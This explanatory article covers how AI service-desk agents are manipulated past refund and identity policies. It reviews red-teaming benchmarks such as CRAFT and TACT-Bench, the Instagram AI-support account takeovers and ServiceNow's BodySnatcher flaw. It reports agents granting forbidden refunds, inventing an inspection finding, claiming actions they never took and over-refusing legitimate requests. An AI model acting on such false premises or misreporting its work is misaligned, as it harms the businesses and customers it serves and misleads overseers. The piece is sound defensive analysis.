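# Attacks on AI service desks and the limits on what their agents may do without approval

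## What an AI service desk does and where its authority lies

An AI service desk is a customer-support desk or an internal IT help desk where an AI agent reads requests and acts on them. The agent is a large language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) connected to the company's other software. Older support chatbots mostly answered questions, but an agent can also look up an order, refund it, reset a password or close the case. Each request has a ticket, which records its description, messages, status and history.

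Companies have adopted such agents quickly. Salesforce's *State of Service* (2026), a survey of 3,075 service professionals in March and April 2026, found that 66% of service organisations used agentic AI, up from 39% a year earlier. When AI took part in resolving a case, it did the work autonomously 40% of the time. Salesforce sells these agents, and resolving a case may require only a correct answer, so the 40% is weak evidence of how often agents change anything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines actions more directly. The company, which develops the Claude models, had Claude classify 998,481 operations that agents requested through its public interface. About 0.8% looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer, and customer service made up at most a few percent of the traffic. Many consequential changes are reversible, so 0.8% is a minimum for the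 share of operations that were consequential. Together, the two studies suggest that desks able to act are now common, but the share of their work that changes something is still unclear.

### One request from arrival to closure

Suppose a shop's service desk may refund an order within 30 days of delivery, to the original payment method. That rule is the desk's policy, which sets out what the organisation allows and for whom. The desk's agent has five tools, which look up orders, edit tickets, issue refunds, change the email address on an account and send email. The order lookup only reads data. The other four perform write actions, meaning that they change something or send something out. The email-address tool needs as much care as the refund tool, because whoever controls the address can usually reset the account's password.

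Vendors already sell something close to this. Intercom's *Fin Procedures* describes the support-software company's agent as reading order status and transaction history from systems such as Shopify and Stripe, then issuing refunds, updating addresses or cancelling orders in the same conversation.

Twelve days after delivery, a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The desk's software opens a ticket and assembles the model's context, which is the text the model takes as input. The context contains the developer's instructions (including the refund rule), a description of each tool, the customer's message and anything already in the ticket. The model receives all of this as one sequence.

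The model can reach the order database only through a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its details, in this case looking up an order number. Ordinary software runs the lookup and adds the result, including the delivery date and payment method, to the model's context. The model then outputs a second call, for a refund, which the software passes to the payment processor, and the processor issues the refund. The model drafts a reply, the email tool sends it, and one more call notes the refund on the ticket and closes it. Closing a ticket is an operation like the others. Intercom's developer documentation page *Update a conversation* covers changes to a support record and points to separate requests for replying, assigning, closing and snoozing.

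The authority to move the shop's money lies in the credentials that the software uses when it runs a call. The customer doesn't have that authority, and neither does a language model on its own. The credentials' permission scope, the set of data and operations they allow, is the outer limit on what the agent can do. According to AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*, whoever designs an agent on ServiceNow's platform for business workflows sets who may invoke it and which data it can reach, and the agent can ask a user for approval before continuing. But a permission scope is usually coarse. If the shop's credentials allow refunds in general, the payment processor will accept one for an order delivered 12 days ago or 400 days ago, so something else has to enforce the 30-day rule.

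### Where the 30-day rule can sit

The easiest place for the shop to put its refund rule is in the model's instructions. Someone writes the rule in plain English and can change it in a minute, and the model applies it sensibly to requests nobody foresaw. The shop can also put the rule in code that runs between the model and the payment processor, compares the delivery date with today's date, and rejects the call if more than 30 days have passed. Or it can leave the decision to an employee, in which case the desk pauses until the employee accepts or rejects the refund.

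What separates these is when they act. Instructions influence which call the model proposes. Once the model has output a refund call for an order delivered 45 days ago, the instructions have had their chance, and nothing consults them again before the money moves. A policy check in code or an approval step comes after the proposal and before the operation, so either can still stop it. (An employee can wave a bad refund through, of course, but she at least had the opportunity to refuse.)

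OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a human support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to mislead them, so deterministic systems, which apply a fixed rule the same way every time, cap what the worker can refund. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human would have in the same job and building those for the agent. It also expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person does. This is the best argument for relying on the model itself, though OpenAI adds that using such a model is not always feasible or affordable. Even if the model is harder to deceive, a shop that caps refunds for its most trusted employee has little reason to remove the cap for an agent.

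Real products mix the three. Intercom's *Fin Procedures explained* describes procedures written in natural language, with code for steps such as eligibility checks and date calculations, and a handoff to a human colleague in sensitive cases. Intercom's *Access and availability* gives the example of a cancellation that runs only if the order has not yet left the warehouse. Customers can write the conditions in a procedure in either natural language or Python code. A Python test on the delivery date is a policy check in code, but a natural-language condition presumably depends on a model's interpretation, in which case it belongs with the instructions, even if it looks like a rule on the screen.

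Many organisations seem to rely on the weaker option. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers who named their two main controls for AI. Instructions and constraints built into the AI itself ranked near the top, alongside outside containment and human oversight. About a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, which ranked last. The article's expert commentary comes from Illumio, a security vendor, which is a reason for some caution about the framing.

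### Lies, planted instructions and the confused deputy

Suppose someone wants the refund on day 45. Getting the agent to take an action the policy forbids is a policy bypass, and there are two broad ways to attempt it.

In direct manipulation, the person talking to the agent misleads it. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, give the example of a traveller whose ticket does not qualify for cancellation. The traveller falsely claims that they bought insurance or that the airline cancelled the flight, and does not mention the fare class that would disqualify the request. The attack involves nothing technical and succeeds when the agent accepts a statement that it should have checked against the booking record.

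A planted instruction is text that someone puts in a ticket or other record so that an agent reading it later obeys it. The customer whose request the agent is handling may be honest. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV to make the recruiter's model approve it. In the shop, the instruction might be in an old ticket message or a note on an order. The technical name is indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the shorter term "prompt injection" only for a third party misleading the model, while other writers also apply it to users who persuade a chatbot to abandon its role.

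Both routes exploit the fact that the agent has authority the attacker lacks. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this problem its name and illustrated it with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code for the machine, had permission to write files in its own home directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

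Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". Tymshare gave it authority to write the statistics, the user gave it authority to write the debugging output, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A user could then give the compiler only files the user was already entitled to change.

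The shop's agent is in the same position as the compiler. It uses the shop's credentials to issue refunds that customers ask for, and a bare refund call doesn't record whose request led to it. Hardy also observed that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when Tymshare added the extra permission. I think this part of the story carries over best. A support bot that takes customers at their word does limited harm while it can only answer questions. If the shop gives it a refund tool, the same credulity costs the shop money, even though nobody has changed the bot's instructions.

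### Why a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

David C argues that language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries, which protect databases against SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. A parameterised query sends the command and the surname separately, so the database never interprets the surname as a command. In his account, a model can't be told in the same way which text to obey and which only to read, because it has no separate machinery for instructions and data. It has a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable" deputy, meaning that its designer can only reduce the chance of confusion and the damage it does, whereas Hardy's compiler could be repaired.

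Developers put markers around customer text or warn the model to treat it as information only. These labels help, but the model processes them as more text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering that falls short of a hard security boundary.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. A model converts every token into a list of numbers, using the same conversion for the developer's rules and for a customer's complaint. Suppose an ideal detector sees one of the model's internal representations and must say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. Its lowest possible error rate is

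½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations to 1 when the distributions do not overlap at all. At TV = 0 the detector is flipping a coin. At 0.98 it errs 1% of the time. It is perfect only with no overlap whatsoever.

Overlap is certain in the initial conversion, because a word such as "should" gets the same numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper inside the model, where representations also reflect position and context, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap rather than derive it. That assumption seems reasonable to me, but the theorem depends heavily on it. The theorem rules out a guarantee from within the model, but it does not estimate how often a real desk would fail. It explicitly excludes systems where a mechanism outside the model, such as the shop's date check, decides whether a tool call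 may run.

Better separation would also not protect against false claims. Pant and colleagues want decisions about tools to depend on what untrusted text means, and never on irrelevant differences in how someone encoded it. A false delivery date changes the meaning, so a model that satisfied this property perfectly could still refund a customer who lied about the date, unless something compares the claim with the order record.

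### Wrong answers, forbidden actions and corrupted tickets

Reports of chatbot failures often group together events that need different defences. Fast Company recounts a case in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount rule, and a customer bought full-price tickets expecting a partial refund later. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. The chatbot gave a wrong answer but made no tool calls, so a check on tool calls would not have helped. A Chevrolet dealership's chatbot also produced only text when it agreed to sell a $76,000 vehicle for one dollar, but in that case a user had deliberately manipulated it.

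A forbidden action happens only if a tool call runs. In the shop, this means the day-45 refund reaches the payment processor. Nakash and colleagues use this stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the agent performs the specific unauthorised action the attacker wanted. An agent that gets confused and calls the wrong tool has failed at its job, but the attack does not count as a success. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker obtains the forbidden action, so it can be low for an agent that is simply bad at using its tools.

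The third outcome is a corrupted ticket, where the agent writes something false into the record or removes something true. Some evidence suggests that AI agents in general damage records. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a 2026 survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Security, which sells protection for AI agents. Half had confirmed or suspected an unintended or unauthorised action by an agent in the previous year, and more than four in ten of those said an agent had modified or deleted data. The survey covers agents of every kind and includes accidents and suspected incidents, so it does not measure how often attackers alter support tickets.

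An error made with the ticket editor can weaken later identity checks, though this is probably the tool the shop would be happiest to leave unchecked, since it moves no money. If the agent wrongly records that a customer proved her identity, an employee who opens the ticket a week later to handle a request to change the account's email address has little reason to ask her for proof again.

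## Talking an agent past its policy

A customer who wants a refund that the shop's rules forbid can mislead the agent about her case, even though she can't edit the rules or the order records. If she says that a kettle delivered 45 days ago arrived last week, and the agent doesn't look up the order, it can correctly apply the 30-day rule to a false date. Leaving out a disqualifying fact, such as a traveller's fare class, works the same way.

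Persistence also helps attackers. In a study published in June 2025, Nakash and colleagues at IBM Research looked at how simulated conversations of this kind went wrong. The attack typically failed once an agent recognised bad intent or refused firmly. But when an agent had merely turned down a false claim, the customer could often succeed by repeating it later in the conversation.

### Benchmarks with cooperative customers

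The IBM study reuses *τ-bench*, a benchmark that was not designed to study attacks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, created it to test whether an agent could serve customers while following a company's rules. Each task gives the agent a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer, following private instructions about who the customer is and what they want.

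Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one final state of the database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the actual database with the correct one and checks that the agent's replies contained any information the customer needed. The exact wording of the replies doesn't matter. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed about 61% of the 115 retail tasks and 35% of the 50 airline tasks. An agent fails a task if the final database is wrong, but the scoring can miss a breach of procedure, such as processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

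The benchmark's software enforces some of the rules and leaves others to the model. For example, the software returns an error if the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile. But the agent has to work out how many bags an airline customer must pay for, and the software accepts whatever number the agent enters.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecoms help desk where the customer has tools as well. The simulated customer can check the status bar on a mock phone or switch off airplane mode when the agent asks. A program assembled 2,285 tasks from smaller problems, and the standard test uses 114 of them. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of those 114. Success rates were around 20 points higher when the agent controlled every tool itself, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in guiding another person. The agent can look up the customer's account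 but has to rely on the customer to report the state of the phone, so that part of the customer's story is the hardest to check.

Barres and colleagues also measured how often the simulated customers made mistakes. The original retail customers had an error rate of 40%, with 12% critical errors, and the telecoms customers had an error rate of 16%, with 6% critical errors. Every result below comes from simulated customers of some kind, so some of the noise comes from the customers.

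### Turning a service test into an attack test

Nakash and colleagues converted τ-bench into an attack benchmark called τ-break. For the airline cases, they ran an agent with no policy on the 50 original tasks and had it do whatever the customer asked. They listed the actions it took that a correct agent would not have taken. After inspecting the list by hand, they kept 20 cases in which the customer's request would clearly breach the policy.

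The 30 retail cases came from adding a rule that the agent must authenticate the customer before any sensitive action, and giving it a new tool for doing so. Carrying out a request that was harmless in the original benchmark became a violation if the agent had not authenticated the customer first.

The attacker, CRAFT, splits the work among four language-model components. One finds the parts of the policy relevant to the request, another plans a false premise, and a third lists true facts that the customer should not mention. The fourth holds the conversation, which can run to 30 turns. Each case ran four times, for 80 airline attempts and 120 retail attempts per pair of models.

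With GPT-4o as both the customer's voice and the airline's agent, the results were:

| Approach | Success on one attempt | Success within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional appeals | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Plain request | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| Stock jailbreak | 35.0% | 50.0% |

In the baseline test, customers asked for something forbidden without any planned deception, and GPT-4o gave it to them in 34 of 80 attempts. Planning raised the success rate by 27.5 percentage points. The stock jailbreak, a well-known generic text meant to make a model drop its restrictions, succeeded six fewer times out of 80 than the plain request. This may be because such a text is easy to recognise as an attack, but the difference is small.

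Nakash and colleagues then removed parts of CRAFT to see which ones mattered. Success on one attempt fell to 46.6% without the component that plans the deception, and to 55.0% without the one that analyses the policy. So most of the gain over a plain request came from a false story that fitted the rules. The component that lists facts to withhold seems to have mattered much less, since removing it lowered success by 2.5 points, or two attempts. Yet Nakash and colleagues had concluded from the transcripts that this kind of avoidance was important. The planner may already have been steering the customer away from awkward facts.

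GPT-4o resisted manipulation far better in the retail cases. CRAFT got it to skip authentication in 2.5% of single attempts and in 6.7% of cases within four attempts, or three successful conversations across two of the 30 cases. Qwen2.5-70B, the weakest agent in the study, failed in 31.7% of single attempts and in 46.7% of cases within four.

Why would the same model, facing the same attacker, fail 70% of the time in one setting and 2.5% in the other? The study doesn't isolate the cause, but the two rules differ in a way that probably matters. The authentication rule tells the agent to use a particular tool before acting, whatever the customer says. The airline rules depend on facts about the booking, and the agent can get those facts either from the record or from the customer. A false story can replace a lookup much more easily than it can replace a required step. (Deployed desks that have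 no identity check at all are a separate problem.)

In the airline cases, the software evidently accepted the forbidden changes when the agent requested them. If it had enforced the cancellation rules as it does the rules on payment methods, it would have rejected those requests with error messages.

### Why repeated attempts favour the attacker

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails in one conversation can succeed in the next. Nakash and colleagues summarise their repeated runs with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a case with n recorded runs, c of them successful attacks, the estimate is

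pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The published figure is the average over all cases.

If two of a case's four runs succeeded, the formula gives 1 − 2/4, or 50%, for one attempt. For two attempts, only one of the six possible pairs of runs consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or 83.3%.

That is higher than the 75% chance of getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin, because the formula picks two different runs out of the four on record and so can't pick the same failure twice. The average over many cases with the same underlying odds is still 75%, since some will happen to show only one success in four, or none.

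Yao and colleagues had proposed a counterpart to this measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If success for the desk means staying within the policy, the desk's pass^k and the attacker's pass@k add up to 100%. In the example above, the desk has a 16.7% chance of staying within the policy in both of two attempts. The customer needs only one agent to break the policy. A customer who is refused loses a few minutes, and unless the desk links conversations, the next agent has no record of the last attempt.

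CRAFT's success rate varied widely between airline cases. If every attempt had had an independent 70% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would have succeeded in 99% of cases, but the actual figure was 85.0%. The published rates for one, two, three and four attempts imply that 11 of the 20 cases succeeded in all four runs, one in three runs, four in two, one in a single run and three in none. So CRAFT didn't need a second attempt for more than half of the forbidden requests. Retrying made the difference in a handful of cases, and the choice of request mattered more.

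### Repeating the rules to the model

The easiest defence is to change the agent's prompt, the instructions it works from. Nakash and colleagues tried three versions on five models, with GPT-4o as the attacker. In the first, they marked off the policy with special tags and told the model that the policy outranked anything the customer said. In the second, they repeated the full policy before every reply, in case the model had lost track of it during a long conversation. In the third, they repeated only the rules relevant to the current request.

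Reminding the model of the relevant rules helped most, and reminding it of the full policy helped somewhat less. Telling the model that the policy came first did not make it consistently put the policy first. None of the three defences reliably stopped a customer who kept trying. Even with reminders of the relevant rules, CRAFT succeeded within four attempts in more than 80% of cases, close to the rate for the weaker defences.

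This is roughly what one should expect if the attacks succeed because the agent believes false facts. A reminder restates the 30-day rule, but the customer with the kettle is lying about the date, not disputing the rule. The reminder could prompt the agent to look up the order, but nothing forces it to.

A safety prompt worked much better in a newer study, *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested personal agents against impostors trying to extract money or information. These agents manage a user's own payments and messages and aren't service desks, but the persuasion is similar. In the Chinese-language tasks, the prompt cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%. When the attacker's messages also contained commands aimed at the model, the prompt only cut the rate from 68.8% to 45.0%.

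The drawback was that GPT-5.4 also refused many legitimate requests, 45% without the safety prompt and 55% with it, which is too many for a shop's refund desk. With the safety prompt, the attack success rate against GLM-5 fell from 61.8% to 36.9%, but the model more often claimed to have done something, such as calling the police, when it had made no tool call. These false claims rose from 187 to 221. On a service desk, one could easily end up in the ticket as a record of a check that never happened.

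### Whether newer models resist better

The IBM study used old models, and all its customers and bookings were synthetic. Its attacker had the full policy, which many real customers would not have, and this probably raised the success rates. But the attacker did not learn from one attempt to the next, as a determined customer would, which may have lowered them. With only 20 airline cases, chance could have greatly affected the results.

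The best current evidence suggests that the weakness has shrunk but is still there. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop in which a hostile customer cannot see the policy and has to work out its limits through conversation. The agent has the policy, which explicitly prohibits what the customer wants. Each of the 17 scenarios, such as redirecting a refund or returning something too late, has nine versions with different names and orders. GPT-5.6 Sol plays the customer, changes tactics when the agent resists, and finally settles for a permitted alternative if there is one.

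| Agent | Made a forbidden tool call | Failed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.4% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.8% | 33.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.9% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 21.6% | 42.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 22.9% | 48.4% |

The right-hand column, the study's headline measure, includes conversations where the agent refused the forbidden request but then failed to complete the permitted one. Those conversations account for 22 of the 28 points for Claude Opus 4.8. The column on forbidden calls is much closer to an attack success rate.

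On that measure, the three stronger models did roughly two to four times better than the other three in the same test. This is better evidence of improvement than comparing 6.0% with CRAFT's 70.0%, because those two figures come from different cases and from attackers with different knowledge. The sample is still small. Claude Opus 4.8 made forbidden calls in nine of 149 conversations, and because the test used nine near-copies of each scenario, all nine could come from a single weakness.

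In one of the conversations, a simulated customer pressed Claude Opus 4.8 for a new gift card over fifteen messages and falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved it. The agent checked the account, found no such approval and kept refusing. It then refunded the order to a gift card already on file, as the policy allowed.

In another conversation, the policy required an inspection before the shop could replace a damaged sofa without collecting the old one. The agent explained the required steps, and the customer then answered as though they had already happened. The agent shipped a new sofa and gave a technician's finding as the reason, although no technician had visited. The missing safeguard was a check of the inspection record before the agent ordered the replacement. Hiding the policy from customers offers limited protection, because a helpful agent will often explain it, as this one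 did.

The agents failed more often on the hostile request when they had first completed an unrelated, legitimate one for the same customer. The broader failure rate, which includes unfinished permitted requests, rose to 42.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 50.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute this to trust built up by the first task. They also checked whether conversation length could explain the rise, but ordinary attacks stretched over about as many turns did not produce the same increase.

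Two of the agents also received the full policy again just before the hostile request. The reminder made no overall difference, with failure rates of 50.4% without it and 51.3% with it. This makes forgetting an unlikely explanation for the extra failures. However, the test used a single reminder of the whole policy, so repeating the relevant rules before every reply might still help.

Banking looks harder than retail. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four agents at a simulated bank against fraudulent callers. The agents handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of 107 cases safely, with Gemini 3.6 Flash doing best. They did worst on the nine cases involving money mules, who pass other people's money through their own accounts. No agent handled more than two of these safely. In such cases the caller can be a genuine customer whose transfer looks valid on its own, and the warning sign may be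 something they said several minutes earlier.

The remaining cases do not all involve a forbidden action, because an agent could also fail by not recognising the fraud or by giving the wrong reason when it passed the case to a person. Pai and Xian, who work at the software company LeanMCP, describe the results as preliminary. Each case ran once, and a language model did all the grading. One comparison is still useful for anyone running a real desk. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 64.5% when it was given the right policy documents and 51.0% when it had to find them among 698.

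None of these tests put GPT-6 on a service desk. In a study by He and colleagues, it acted as a personal agent, and impostors succeeded in 16.9% of the Chinese-language tasks, the lowest rate of any model without extra training or a safety prompt. But GPT-6 verified only 13.8% of the claims it could have checked. Its resistance seems to come mostly from general caution, which is less dependable than checking claims. Resistance can also vary by language. Impostors succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 18.1% of the Chinese tasks and 43.1% of the English ones, although the two sets also differ in their scenarios.

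### Deliberate bypass and ordinary error

Agents break policies even when no one deceives them, and a desk's operator needs to know what share of violations happen this way. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, measured such violations while developing a separate program that checks an agent's actions. They ran three models four times on each of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, with the usual cooperative customers. The agent should refuse in 24 of the tasks and make a change in the other 26.

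Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 23 of the 24 refusal tasks correctly in all four runs, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each handled 18. All three did much worse when the customer was entitled to a change. Of those 26 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 13 right every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro got six and GPT-5.4 got five. An agent can fail without breaching policy, for example by booking the wrong flight. Still, a company that looked only at attacks would miss most of the failures in these tasks.

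Kang and colleagues also added simple lies to the refusal tasks and tested GPT-5.4 again. The model still handled 18 of the 24 tasks correctly in every run when falsely told that a supervisor had approved the request, and 17 when falsely told that the customer had already proved their identity. Adding a single generic lie therefore barely lowered its performance. CRAFT's much larger effect on GPT-4o came from stories tailored to the particular rule and from continued pressure. The two tests also used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

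Agents that make fewer ordinary errors may not be better at resisting attackers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen much more. They deliberately left out attacks. One of their measures scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Consistency therefore does not guarantee safety, since an agent that grants the same forbidden refund every time gets a perfect score. But when an agent is inconsistent, a customer who is refused may get the refund by asking again.

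A deliberate bypass and an error can look identical in the ticket. In one of the conversations that Hashemi Rad and colleagues published, a simulated customer asked Mistral-Large-3 to take back a $549 smartwatch after the 30-day return window had closed. The customer gave a correct name, postcode and order number, and said yes when asked to confirm. The agent looked up the order, saw the delivery date and processed the return anyway. The simulation had given this customer a hostile aim, but an honest person who had lost track of the date could have written the same messages. A check that compared the delivery date with the date of the request before the agent processed the return would have stopped it in either case.

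## When the identity check is missing

The simulated customer who returned the smartwatch gave a correct name, postcode and order number, but anyone holding the packing slip could have done the same. A date check does not stop a stranger from getting a refund on someone else's recent order or a new password for someone else's account. Such a request can satisfy all the desk's rules except the one requiring it to come from the account's owner.

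That rule was central to two well-documented cases. In one, outsiders took over thousands of Instagram accounts. In the other, a security researcher showed that an outsider could act as any user of a company's ServiceNow system, though no real intrusion was known when the flaw became public.

### The Instagram takeovers

Meta (2026), which owns Instagram, released an AI support assistant worldwide in March and promised round-the-clock help with tasks such as updating a password. People locked out of an account can't log in to ask for help, so the assistant also had to serve logged-out users. According to Meta's *Customer support*, that part of the service starts with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

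The failure was in a tool for these locked-out users, which Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, calls High Touch Support. A user could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the address the user gave differed from the one on the account. It did not check this properly, so it sent reset links to addresses not associated with the account. Whoever received a link could choose a new password for the account.

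Journalists who watched videos of the takeovers described an extra step. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that the assistant first emailed a verification code to the address the attacker had supplied, and TechCrunch confirmed that the attacker's mailbox had received one. Such a code proves only that the requester can read the mailbox it went to, so although this step resembles an identity check, it can't establish who owns the account when the requester has chosen the mailbox.

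The assistant also seems to have given some weight to location. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) quotes an earlier Meta announcement that its systems had become better at recognising people's usual devices and familiar locations. Although an unfamiliar location is a good reason for suspicion, a familiar one is poor evidence of identity because a stranger can fake it, as several outlets reported these attackers did.

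Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from the owner's phone, blocked the takeover. In early reports, Engadget cited researchers who believed that accounts with this protection had also been taken over, while Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the hackers said their method failed against such accounts. Meta's letter supports the hackers' account. The tool could still send the link and the stranger could still set a new password, but a separate check at login then kept the stranger out.

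### How long it lasted and how many people it affected

The abuse began on 17 April 2026 and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Engadget cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March, so the abuse may have started earlier. Meta took more than six weeks to notice, and by then instructions were spreading openly.

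Meta announced on 1 June that it had fixed the problem. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Some of those users may have been discovering earlier takeovers or running into the security checkpoint Meta had placed on affected accounts, so the reports aren't proof that the fix failed.

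Maine's listing gives 20,225 affected people. Meta counted users who had their password reset through the tool, did not have two-factor authentication, and whose accounts had probably been accessed without authorisation. It called the count an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the real owners. According to internal Meta documents cited in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), about 34,000 accounts were affected in some way, attackers breached 20,000 of them, and more than 3,500 had their user names taken and changed. An owner who is recovering a password has little reason to change the user name, so the number of accounts that strangers controlled probably lies between 3,500 and 20,225.

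Some attackers wanted the user names, because short ones sell for large sums. Krebs on Security reported the hackers' claim that what they had taken was worth more than half a million dollars. Other attackers wanted an audience. Pro-Iranian messages appeared on the account of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant and on the Obama White House account, which had been dormant since 2017. The Obama account became the standard example of the attack, but Meta confirmed only that someone had hacked it and disputed that the hacker had used this method.

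Meta told the attorney general in its letter that it had disabled the tool on the day of discovery, removed the faulty code from service and cancelled every outstanding reset link produced that way. Affected users had to authenticate again to regain access. Meta said it would repair the check before relaunching the tool, so that the system compared an email address with existing account information before starting any reset. It also said it was reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

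The internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw describe a narrower response. Meta had agreed to leave all its products on and pause only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. The two accounts are compatible if that experiment was the tool Meta had disabled. In that case, the company closed one way into the AI support system and kept the others open while it was still reviewing them.

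### The dispute over the cause

Meta blamed ordinary software, writing in the letter that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". A spokesperson added, in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, that some backend checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause. If Meta is right, engineers can fix the problem by restoring the comparison, testing that it rejects an unknown address, and relaunching the tool with the same model.

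Many news reports, including one by The Indian Express (2026), called the attack prompt injection. Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) attributed the term to cybersecurity experts who spoke to Reuters. This diagnosis implies that the problem lies in the model, so Meta would need to train it to resist manipulation, write stricter instructions or filter out hostile messages.

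The software developer Simon Willison rejected the label, writing in *1st June 2026* that the case "hardly even qualifies" (Willison, 2026). He advised companies not to connect a support bot to anything that permits an account takeover in one step. On this view, the main mistake was giving a chatbot the power to run the whole recovery process. Meta should take away some of that power even if the model behaves well and the address check works.

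Willison is right about the label. Even in its broader sense, the term covers only cases where a user persuades the model to ignore its instructions, and the attackers in the published videos seem to have asked for a service the tool was built to provide. An honest user who had changed email provider might write much the same message. A filter would have found nothing to block, and a stricter model would have had to refuse both people, because only a check against the account record could distinguish them.

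That doesn't rule out a fault in the model, because Meta has not published the assistant's instructions. If they told it to confirm ownership first and it skipped that step, the model broke the policy and the code failed to catch it. Meta also has a commercial reason to defend the agent, because it introduced a similar product for businesses at around the same time. Even so, Meta's explanation fits the known facts well, and a working comparison of addresses would have stopped the takeovers whatever the model did.

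"Functioned as intended" is still a narrow defence, because it describes only one component and users also depended on the check behind it. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model privileged actions without privileged access controls. Westnedge and Meta agree that a control outside the model was missing or broken, but they disagree about whether this was a bug in a sound design or a flaw in the design itself.

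Meta said that reset links went to addresses that were not on the account, but Krebs on Security and others reported that the assistant first added the new address to the account. If it did, comparing the address with the record is not enough, because the attacker's address is already there when the comparison runs. Meta's promise to check against "existing account information" solves this only if an address added a minute ago doesn't count as existing. Changing the address therefore needs at least as much proof of identity as resetting the password.

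### BodySnatcher

Seven months before Meta discovered the takeovers, Aaron Costello of AppOmni found a related weakness in ServiceNow's platform. AppOmni sells security products for such platforms, including one for ServiceNow's AI agents. Costello describes the flaw in AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, which names it BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, can receive messages from outside programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, so an employee can file a ticket without logging in to ServiceNow. The platform has to confirm that each message comes from an approved program, which sends a secret that is in effect a password for software. It also has to link the sender to an employee's account, and everything in the conversation then runs with that employee's rights.

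ServiceNow added new connections of this kind to let outside software talk to its AI agents, and both steps were weak. Every customer had the same secret, so anyone who learned it could use it against any company where the connections were active. The linking step required only an email address. An outsider with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore talk to the platform as that administrator. This worked even if the company required a second factor and a central login for all its staff, because those controls applied to the normal login, which this route bypassed.

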